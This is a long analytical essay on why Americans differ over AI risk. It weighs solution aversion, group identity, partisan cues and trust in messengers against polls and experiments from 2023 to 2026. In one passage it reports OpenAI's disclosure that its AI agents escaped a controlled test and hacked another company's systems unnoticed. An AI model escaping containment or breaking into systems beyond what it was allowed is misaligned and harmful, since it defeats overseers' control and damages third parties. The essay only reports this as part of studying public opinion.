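Solution aversion differs from loyalty to a group, though both can lead a conservative to reject a warning about the climate. Troy Campbell, one of the researchers who studied solution aversion, told VICE News that the effect came from personal ideology and not from party membership. Suppose a man who strongly opposes regulation moves to a town where all his friends are worried about the climate. If he is protecting his standing with them, he should come to share their worry, but if he is averse to the solution, he should go on doubting the danger as long as the proposed remedy is regulation.

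Experiments have trouble separating solution aversion from defense of a group's position because people associate remedies with the groups that support them. Americans associate a carbon tax with Democrats, so a Republican who reads about one may be reacting to the tax or to its supporters. Kahan's theory also includes some solution aversion, since it says hierarchical individualists resist environmental warnings because accepting them would justify restrictions on industry. But the two explanations propose different motives. Campbell told Duke Today (2014), Duke University's news service, that a cure can be a more immediate threat than the problem it addresses, while in Kahan's account the more immediate threat is losing the approval of one's peers.

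How best to warn the public about AI depends on whether people doubt the danger out of solution aversion, meaning dislike of the proposed remedy, or out of group loyalty. If Republicans doubt the danger because they dislike regulation, a warning should persuade more of them when it comes with a remedy they can accept, such as making companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Democrats might likewise take a warning less seriously if its remedy gave President Trump more power over AI companies. If group loyalty is the cause, changing the remedy should help only when it also changes which side the warning seems to come from. Solution aversion is unlikely to fully explain Republican views on AI, because a majority of Republicans favored strict regulation of AI in April 2025.

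### What the view predicts for AI

If people are protecting their place in a group, the parties should disagree about AI only once opinions about AI mark which side a person is on. The vaccines against hepatitis B and HPV offer a comparison, since both viruses spread through sexual contact. The hepatitis B vaccine became part of routine childhood vaccination in most states without controversy. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, more than 90% of children received it during the same years that state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that people divided more over the HPV vaccine when news reports or the apparent values of the advocates suggested that groups were in conflict over it.

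American opinion on AI is consistent with this view. Democrats and Republicans were close in 2025 but far apart on some questions by the autumn of 2026, when AI had become a campaign issue. Most of the change in concern came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who probably have the most to lose by disagreeing with their side.

But the timing is weak evidence, because people who follow their party's leaders would produce the same pattern. The theory also doesn't predict which issues will come to mark a group, or when, so anyone can look at a gap after it has opened and conclude that the issue became a mark of identity. A fair test would measure whether the issue marks identity separately from the gap, for example by asking people whether they could guess a stranger's party from his opinion of AI, or whether they would hesitate to share their own opinion with friends. If the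 theory is right, the answers should change before the gap opens, or at least along with it.

The direction of the early gap is a bigger problem. If individualists dismiss the risks of industry, Republicans should have been less worried about AI from the start, but they were the more worried party until 2024. Perhaps conservatives first thought of AI as the product of technology companies they regarded as liberal, and only later as an American industry in need of defending. If so, knowing people's values was not enough to predict which party would worry more. Party is only a rough stand-in for worldview, so these polls are not a direct test.

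If this view is right, the gap will also be wider among people who know more about AI. Pollsters could check this by asking a few factual questions about AI and comparing the gap among people with high and low scores. Knowledge should have made little difference in 2023, because AI was not yet a partisan issue, and more difference by late 2026. Even if that happened, the replications of motivated numeracy are a reason not to assume that informed people are twisting the evidence.

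Kahan's argument about the personal consequences of being wrong also implies that group loyalty should influence beliefs about catastrophe more than beliefs about fraud or a person's own job. People who wrongly dismiss warnings about AI voice scams may lose their savings, whereas an individual's correct belief about human extinction would not protect them from it. The 2026 figures point this way, with a gap of seven points on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs and 24 points on whether its risks are "very serious", though the two questions also differ in other ways.

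### Studies of identity and AI

Most research on values and AI relies on surveys. Individualism, egalitarianism, general caution about risk and skepticism about technology all help predict Americans' attitudes toward AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from the theory, proposed by Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky in 1982, that people's views of different dangers are related because they come from the same worldview. It sorts respondents to a Pew Research Center survey into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, then compares how much the groups worry about road safety. A link between the two worries would fit the theory, but it would also appear if some people are more anxious than others.

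Siyu Wang of Villanova University planned to recruit 600 to 800 people for a registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026). Participants first say what they expect AI to do to society. A third of them then think about their membership of an economic group, a third think about their membership of a cultural group, and the rest go straight to the next questions. All participants divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and cultural consequences of AI, and say how far they support policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registry entry, last updated in September 2026, includes no results.

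The trial should show whether thinking about a particular identity changes what people want done about AI. It will provide little evidence on whether identity changes what they believe, because participants report their expectations before they think about their group. The primary outcome is how they divide the $100, and support for policies is a secondary outcome.

The study is also too small to reliably detect modest differences between groups. With 600 people, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between two identity groups only if that difference is at least 0.56 standard deviations. If support for a policy has a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, reflecting on identity would have to move one group over half a point more than the other. That is more than twice the effect that five headlines about existential threats had on people's ratings of AI's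 capabilities in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A null result would therefore not rule out a smaller difference between groups.

An AI version of the HPV experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers could write one argument that AI systems may escape human control and one that they will not, then attribute them at random to fictional experts with recognizable values. If the gap between readers shrank when the experts swapped arguments, group identity would partly explain the gap. If it stayed the same, readers' existing beliefs would be the more likely cause.

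## The view that voters follow their party's leaders

Most people have never had a reason to decide whether an AI system could escape human control, but they will still answer a pollster who asks. Political scientists have long suspected that many such answers follow the positions of politicians the respondents already support. Kahan instead looks to people's values and their standing among friends, which change slowly, whereas a leader can change position in a day.

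### How a leader's opinion reaches a voter

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people have few settled opinions. They pick up arguments from the news, reject those they recognize as coming from the other side, and answer a survey question with whatever is on their mind at the time. People who pay little attention to politics hear few of these arguments and often can't tell which side an argument comes from.

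When the leaders of both parties agree, attentive people in both parties hear the same message and tend to accept it. When the leaders divide, journalists report which side each party is on. Attentive supporters then move toward their own leaders, and everyone else moves later or not at all. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War, which attentive liberals and conservatives both supported until their leaders split over it.

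Imagine two sisters in Ohio who vote Republican and have never thought much about AI. One hears on political podcasts that President Trump wants AI companies to move fast. The other hears about AI only from her son, who uses it for homework. If Zaller is right, the first sister should soon become less worried about AI, while the second should stay about as worried as before, although she would also accept Trump's view if she heard it.

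A single survey can't show whether voters adopt their leaders' opinions or choose leaders who already share theirs. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people during and between campaigns. When an issue became prominent, few people switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, people kept their candidate and changed their opinion to match.

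Barber and Pope tested the same idea with an experiment. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, they used Donald Trump because he had made statements both for and against a range of controversial policies, so they could truthfully attribute a liberal or a conservative position to him and see who followed. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people with little political knowledge were the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* notes that the same experiment found a weaker effect among Democrats for Barack Obama. Conservative values and dislike of liberal remedies don't easily explain why conservatives would move left to follow Trump.

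The result on political knowledge need not contradict Zaller, who expected attentive people to change their views first. Everyone in an experiment sees the leader's position, but in ordinary life the people most ready to follow it are often the last to hear it.

Barber and Pope studied opinions about policy, which can change while belief in a danger stays the same. In survey experiments, people also followed their party less when they learned that lobbyists and donors had shaped its position, even when they still thought their party had the better arguments.

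### Climate change and Covid-19 vaccines

Climate change was not always a partisan issue in the United States. As the Republican presidential candidate in 1988, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect". Party leaders moved apart on the issue over the following decades, and so did their voters. Michael Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2018) attributes Americans' doubts about climate change mainly to political leaders and their doubts about evolution mainly to religion.

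Leaders can also push their opponents away. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of climate coverage and concluded that Republican voters had partly reacted against Democratic politicians, whose warnings featured heavily in the news. If they are right, hearing warnings from Democrats can be enough to make Republicans skeptical, even without a skeptical leader of their own. Similarly, Democrats could become more worried about AI because Trump is not.

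The best experimental evidence on a health risk comes from Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, a study of Covid-19 vaccines conducted when many Republicans were still unvaccinated. Pink and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,480 self-identified Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Trump in a video of one of his speeches. Others saw endorsements from the Democratic Party, and a control group saw neutral material.

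Among the unvaccinated, those who saw the Republican endorsement reported 7.0% higher intentions to get the vaccine than those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than the control group. Participants who saw the Democratic endorsement also said they would be less likely than those in either other group to encourage others to get vaccinated. Pink and colleagues found that the effect was mediated by participants' beliefs about what Republican politicians wanted them to do. This fits the view that people follow their party, though some participants may simply have found Trump more believable.

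The effect is modest, and it concerns what people said they would do. Supporters also don't always follow their leader. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed him. A leader has the most influence over people who are still undecided, and by then many of his supporters had made up their minds about the vaccines.

### Before the parties had positions on AI

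Zaller's theory starts when leaders divide and explains less about why they divide. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the reasons in state legislatures, which began passing AI laws before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed their survey. They also followed four AI laws from 2019 to 2022 through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

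Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Offered a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with only 38% of Republicans.

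Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one.

| Trigger | Where the parties cooperated | Where divisions appeared |
|---|---|---|
| How lawmakers define the problem | Secrecy in software that assesses defendants (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance pricing (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which policy tool they propose | Notice and consent when AI reviews a job applicant's video interview (Illinois, 2019) | Reports to the state on applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
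| Who takes part in the debate | Academics, the largest group of witnesses on facial recognition (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which existing policy area the issue joins | Government use of technology (Idaho, 2019) | Policing and the military (survey answers) |

The Idaho law shows how a change of emphasis can keep an issue out of party politics. It covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, but opponents in committee called the bias theoretical or denied that it existed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed each factor. Lawmakers dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement to open them to inspection, and passed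 the bill unanimously. Support from the bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, also helped.

Four laws are too few to separate the effects of the triggers. The two Colorado laws differed in the problem they addressed, the remedy, the witnesses and the policy area, so any of these could explain why Republicans opposed one as a bloc and split over the other. Only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, and the researchers studied only bills that became law, so they missed any that party conflict blocked.

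Still, the four triggers fit the later polls. The parties divided over AI's environmental effects but not over keeping AI under human control, a goal on which neither party had a history. A warning about loss of control may therefore be better able to persuade people in both parties than a warning about racial bias or emissions, at least until party leaders take sides on it.

Local politicians had even less guidance from their parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Support for regulation rose in both parties, but more among Republicans, a majority of whom favored it by 2023. The researchers saw signs that the parties were converging. These officials seem to have been responding to the technology, since national Republican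 leaders were not then campaigning for AI rules. The surveys don't show what the same officials think now, after three years of party conflict.

### What leaders did in 2025 and 2026

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. Trump's administration reversed federal oversight measures after he returned to office in January 2025, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The original version of Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding, according to Eichen and colleagues, but Congress dropped the provision. That summer the White House released an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation on the grounds that it would keep the United States from dominating the technology.

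Republican leaders in Congress again tried and failed to block state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump then ordered two of his advisers, one of them the AI investor David Sacks, to propose a national framework that would place a minimal burden on companies, according to Toscano and Stone (2026) in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote the report for a group that opposes blocking state laws.

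Some Republicans objected publicly. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said in September 2025 that AI was working against working people and installing a rich and powerful elite. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's effort to override state laws and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there. A Republican voter looking for guidance could find a prominent Republican on either side.

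Democrats turned against the industry more gradually. By March 2026 the firm Blue Rose Research had tested messages that set workers against technology companies. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that objects to this framing, accused the firm of using loaded questions about an economy "already rigged for the elite". Other Democrats wanted their party to go further and be openly anti-AI. According to *What the public really thinks about AI*, they reasoned that voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs, and that Trump was too close to the technology industry to respond. On October 29, 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution against any bailout of AI companies.

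Trump's position became less clear in 2026. In June he signed an executive order that asked AI developers for voluntary measures. Axios reported that in mid-September he dismissed calls for guardrails, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29, according to the Associated Press, he announced an accord under which leading technology firms would police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord has no legal force, but it associated Trump with the idea that AI companies need some kind of check.

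Voters also could not tell from the AI industry's political spending which party the industry favored. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, describes two rival networks of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework instead of state laws. Public First, founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic. Both networks had separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates.

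The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in one Democratic primary in Manhattan. He lost in June. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. HR NEWS reports that The Intercept, which analyzed federal records, attributes this retreat to what the networks had learned about public opinion.

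### Whether voters followed

The timing of changes in opinion fits this view. In Pew Research Center's yearly series, Democrats' concern did not change until 2024, then rose by ten points in the first two surveys after the change of president. According to The Washington Times (2026), an Axios Harris poll found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats' had become much worse. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar change in confidence that American companies will use AI responsibly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no such confidence. By February 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%.

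Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans also moved the most, which Zaller's theory would predict if they follow politics more closely than moderates do. Pollsters could check this directly by comparing people who pay more attention to political news with people in the same party who pay less.

Other evidence fits this view less well. Republican concern fell ten points between 2023 and 2026, and four of those points came by 2024, when Biden was president. The Republican platform in 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, but probably few voters noticed. Democratic concern had risen five points by 2025, before most Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centers. If Democratic voters were responding to a politician then, it was more likely Trump than anyone in their own party.

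Republican voters have also not adopted Trump's position on regulation. In August 2025, shortly after the White House released its AI Action Plan, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that majorities of both parties supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Participants were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but favored the proposals anyway. Weeks after Trump's order of June 2026, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal review of the most advanced models before release (Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly did not think having no regulation was best.

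These polls can reasonably be reconciled with the view that voters follow leaders. Pollsters asked about regulation without telling respondents Trump's position, and many Republicans may not have known it. Hawley and DeSantis also showed them that a Republican could disagree with him. And because the industry's donations were so prominent in the news, some Republicans may have discounted their party's position as the work of lobbyists. But the polls do rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which the president's voters adopt whatever position he takes.

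Even where the timing fits, Democrats may have changed their views for reasons unrelated to any leader. AI systems became much more capable during these years, and Democrats may feel more exposed to them at work. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* suggests that the gap exists because the two parties' supporters tend to work in different industries and occupations.

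Voters may also have been leading the politicians. Democratic strategists tested messages to learn what the public already believed, and the super PACs pulled back after they saw how unpopular data centers were. A politician who follows the polls will appear to have persuaded people who already agreed with him. Finding out who moved first would require comparing monthly counts of what each party's leaders said about AI in the news with monthly polls that repeat the same question. Yearly surveys are too far apart to show this.

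### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to be told which party or leader supports an AI policy or endorses a claim about AI risk. This is the most important gap in the case that party cues shape views on AI, because random assignment made the vaccine study convincing.

Some studies come close to testing this view. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some Americans read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters and others read about Republican candidates doing so, before answering questions about AI regulation. The experiment varied only which party misbehaved, so it doesn't show how people respond when their own party wants regulation. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Green supporters in Germany were more in favor of moderating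 what AI systems produce than other parties' supporters were. The researchers attribute this to signals from party leaders, but the finding is a correlation, and people who want moderation may support those parties for related reasons.

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy a statement about AI by a fictitious politician with no party (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). A pessimistic statement about jobs raised the share who wanted the government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Opinions about AI policy could evidently be changed, as the theory requires, but here an argument changed them without a party's backing.

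Toscano and Stone showed almost 6,200 voters real quotations about AI and, with good reason, removed the speakers' names so that opinions of the speakers would not affect the answers. In the national results, 44% agreed with an attack on AI by Hawley, a Republican senator, and 35% with a call to cut red tape by Sacks, a Trump adviser. Showing the names to a random half of the voters would have tested how much a speaker's name can add to support for an argument.

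Trump has since dismissed guardrails and also promoted an accord that includes outside auditors, which gives researchers the kind of material that Barber and Pope used. A survey could show one group of Republicans the first position, show another group the second, and tell a third group nothing about him. It should then ask separately whether the government should require audits and how likely AI is to escape human control. If only the answers about audits differed between the groups, Trump would be influencing what his supporters want done about AI but not how dangerous they think it is. Democrats should take the same survey, since the research on climate news suggests that a statement by Trump could move them in the opposite direction.

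## The view that people judge the messenger

Republicans who became more willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine after watching Trump endorse it may have done so just because they found him believable, and people can believe someone without being loyal to his party. Few people can check whether an AI system might escape human control, so most people may judge such a claim by whether they trust the person making it.

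Trust in a source depends on its competence, honesty and lack of a personal stake, and a speaker can have some of these without the others. A mechanic who says your brakes are worn out may be competent and honest, but he earns money if you agree. Scholars of public administration use a similar list, with benevolence in place of lack of a personal stake. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues drew on that list in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) to measure Americans' trust in governments and AI companies.

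The heads of AI companies do well on only some of these tests, because they know as much as almost anyone about the most advanced systems but also have some of the largest financial stakes in them. Whether their warnings persuade people therefore depends largely on what listeners think their motives are.

### When a speaker has something to lose

People usually find a statement more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. American courts reason this way when they admit some second-hand statements as evidence because the statements harmed the interests of the person who made them. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded readers more when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less.

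An invented example shows why this makes sense. Suppose that 100 companies sell a new product and half of them privately think it is dangerous. If a warning drives customers away, perhaps 20 of the worried companies and one of the others will issue one, so 20 of the 21 warnings are sincere. If a warning attracts investors instead, perhaps 40 of the worried companies and 30 of the others will issue one. Then only 40 of the 70 warnings are sincere, and a listener learns little from one. A formal model of belief would represent how much the listener learns as the weight given to the warning.

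The argument over AI companies' warnings is mostly about which of these two worlds we live in.

### Why an AI company might warn about AI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, all said it was time to slow the pace of AI development. This appears to go against their commercial interests. A slower pace delays the products their companies depend on, and a chief executive who says his industry may endanger the public invites lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI also made a disclosure that seems unlikely to help sales. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, it revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, without either company noticing at first.

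Employees who warn about AI can lose more than their bosses do. A researcher at Anthropic publicly quit in September because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Because he gave up his job, his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing for the company.

Skeptics point out that a company that calls its product a danger to humanity is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, and investors may pay attention only to the claim about power. Companies can also use warnings to shape regulation. In Vox's 2023 article *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noted that OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence or of models above a certain threshold. None of the products it was already selling fell into those categories. In her view, technology companies expect some regulation and support mild versions to prevent bolder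 ones. Vox added that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules while publicly calling for regulation.

Critics also often suspect that large companies want expensive safety requirements because small competitors can't afford them. This doesn't fit well with West's account, because rules that apply only above a high threshold fall mainly on the largest companies, and rules mild enough to leave existing products alone are unlikely to ruin a start-up. A company might still hope for either kind, but critics who make both accusations need to say which rules they mean.

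The weakest point in the case for the executives' sincerity is that they asked the whole industry to slow down. A company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals, but it may keep its lead if everybody pauses, so it has much less to lose by asking for an industry-wide slowdown.

Anthropic has funded the campaign network that wants stricter AI rules, and OpenAI's president has funded its rival, so a listener could reasonably believe one company's warning and doubt another's. A company can also profit from a true warning, so knowing its motive doesn't tell a listener whether AI is dangerous.

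### How the public takes these warnings

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news about calls to slow AI development. Slowing it would be a good thing according to 55%, and a bad thing according to 13%. The poll also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

We can't tell from these answers what people thought of the companies' motives. Someone who took the executives at their word would favor slowing down, and so would someone who thought them reckless and wanted the government to stop them. Most voters also seem to have wanted a slowdown before the executives did. In the July 2023 survey reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, commissioned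 that survey, and its question differed from the one in 2026.

The closest to direct evidence is a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in mid-September. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian account of the results, reports that the public considers researchers' warnings authentic. This suggests that most people don't regard the whole debate as a publicity stunt. But the finding is about warnings from researchers, and people may trust a scientist who resigns more than an executive who stays.

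Americans have attitudes that would lead them to suspect the executives. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters in which only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to prioritize safety enough. About three-quarters of Republicans and four-fifths of Democrats thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The poll's sponsor, Demand Progress, was campaigning against Republican attempts to block state AI laws, but the distrust is too widespread for a slanted question to explain all of it.

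In the same month, however, 28% of registered voters told Fox News that they would prefer the technology industry to oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The top three are too close to rank, but a distrusted industry still did as well as Congress. Perhaps people doubt the companies' motives but assume that nobody else understands the technology.

No published experiment appears to have tested which motive people assume. Researchers could show everyone the same warning from the head of an AI company, tell a third of participants that new rules would cut the company's sales, tell another third that the rules would mainly hurt its rivals, and tell the rest nothing. The last group would have to assume a motive themselves. If they believed the warning about as much as the group told that the company would lose sales, most people probably take such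 warnings as admissions against the company's interest.

### Scientists who study AI

Surveys of trust in AI scientists more clearly separate competence from the other parts of trust. Walter and colleagues asked national samples to rate scientists on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5. The table shows four of these qualities, and higher numbers always mean a better opinion.

| Average rating | AI scientists, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
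|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 |

People rated AI scientists almost as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. They gave AI scientists a very low rating on unintended consequences, one of the questions about prudence, so an AI scientist who warns of such consequences is speaking to people who already expect them.

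Political ideology had little to do with people's opinions of AI scientists. It explained 31% of the variation in overall ratings of climate scientists in 2023, but 7% for AI scientists in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Adding the news outlets that people followed raised the figure to 49% for climate scientists, but to only 7% for AI scientists in 2025. Liberals were more willing than conservatives to support federal funding for climate research, but ideology did not predict support for funding AI research.

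The 2% figure may hold only for the period when it was measured. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.48 points higher than conservatives did in 2024 but only 0.28 points higher in 2025. The two groups' ratings may have been about to cross, as the parties' levels of general concern about AI did in 2025.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that in October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. But the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. So, at least in that survey, a partisan divide over whether scientists serve the public existed before one over the size of the risk. Nobody appears to have repeated these questions in 2026.

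Data on companies give a rough idea of how much may have changed since. In February 2026, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to have little or no confidence that American companies would use AI responsibly. If the parties are the same size, party accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in answers, because most of the disagreement lies within each party. The gap would have to exceed 50 points to reach the 31% found for climate scientists. Trust in those who make AI was probably still far less partisan in early 2026 than trust in climate scientists, but this is less certain for the autumn, after AI had become a campaign issue.

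A warning can also change what people think of the scientist who gives it. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, showed 808 Americans an opinion article by a fictional scientist. Depending on the group, he warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, and he never proposed a remedy. Compared with people who read the flu warning, those who read the marijuana warning thought he was more conservative and those who read the climate change warning thought he was more liberal, although most still placed him near the middle. They also found him less credible than the flu group did, by about half a point on an eight-point scale for the marijuana warning and a third of a point for the climate change warning.

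Liberals who took Wilson for a conservative because of the marijuana article trusted him less, and conservatives trusted him more. The political associations of the topic affected trust here, so a researcher who finds that Republicans distrust a scientist and doubt the scientist's warning can't assume that the distrust came first. Now that Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, a scientist who warns about it may sound liberal, whatever the scientist's politics.

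People who respect science in general aren't more worried about AI either. Eom and colleagues divided people by how much authority they thought science should have. Those in the highest group were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to call AI very beneficial for society (37% against 18%), but slightly less likely to call it very risky (48% against 53%).

### Companies and the government as regulator

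Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and again in February 2026 how confident they were in companies and in the government. The figures are for people with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

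In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies, because the parties moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. Opinions of government changed much more. Republicans were 16 points more skeptical of government than Democrats in 2024, but 13 points less skeptical in 2026.

Most of this reversal probably happened as soon as the presidency changed hands. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in March 2025, two months after Trump's return, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, though the question was worded a little differently from those in the other surveys. Democrats had lost faith in the people who would be regulating AI rather than in regulation itself, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate it, compared with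 a third of Republicans.

This makes it hard to separate trust from party loyalty as an explanation. When people's trust in a regulator depends on whether their own party runs it, a federal warning about AI would persuade different people under different presidents. But party doesn't fully explain distrust, because 61% of Republicans still had little or no confidence in the government with a Republican in the White House. That may be why proposals that rely on neither the companies nor a particular administration are popular. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

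Individual companies' reputations also differ by party. In the Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which first appeared in the poll in 2026, had a one-point gap between the parties. Earlier that year, Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies in the poll, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

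Anthropic may have earned trust from both parties through a refusal that cost it government business. Or Republicans may have liked it less after its quarrel with the administration, and Democrats more, which left the two parties' ratings about even while other AI companies drifted toward the Republicans. Without a score from 2024, there is no way to tell which is right. Either way, voters don't seem to treat AI companies as a single messenger.

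### Five quotations without names

In a study for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone had voters read unattributed quotations from five prominent people in random order.

| Speaker | Substance of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
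| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser | America should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Voters did not know who was speaking, so the results don't show whom they trust. The pope's statement did well, but it asked for something almost anyone would endorse, while Andreessen's made a sweeping claim that 31% rejected. Altman's statement was optimistic, so it can't show how people respond to a warning from the head of an AI company.

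The test is still useful as a baseline for a survey that adds the names, and Altman would be the most interesting case. When his prediction was anonymous, 38% supported it and 18% opposed it. If support fell sharply once people learned he had made it, that would show that his position counts against him even when he has good news.

### Trust and support for slowing AI in 2023

Bullock and colleagues surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 about their trust in AI companies and government and their support for slowing AI development. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers vary) scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for a slowdown, while the same difference in trust in government went with a score 0.23 standard deviations higher. Conservatives and liberals supported a slowdown equally, although conservatives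 were more in favor of banning some advanced systems.

When the researchers also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link with trust in companies fell by about half, to 0.14. So part of the link may exist because trusting the companies leads people to see less danger. Fear of AI could equally lead people to distrust the companies that make it.

The result for government needs more caution, because trust in government and support for a slowdown were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A positive link appeared only when the researchers compared people with equal trust in companies and in AI. Two of their three questions about government also asked whether it had the power to regulate AI, so the finding may mainly mean that people support regulation more when they think it would work.

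### Republicans in the autumn of 2026

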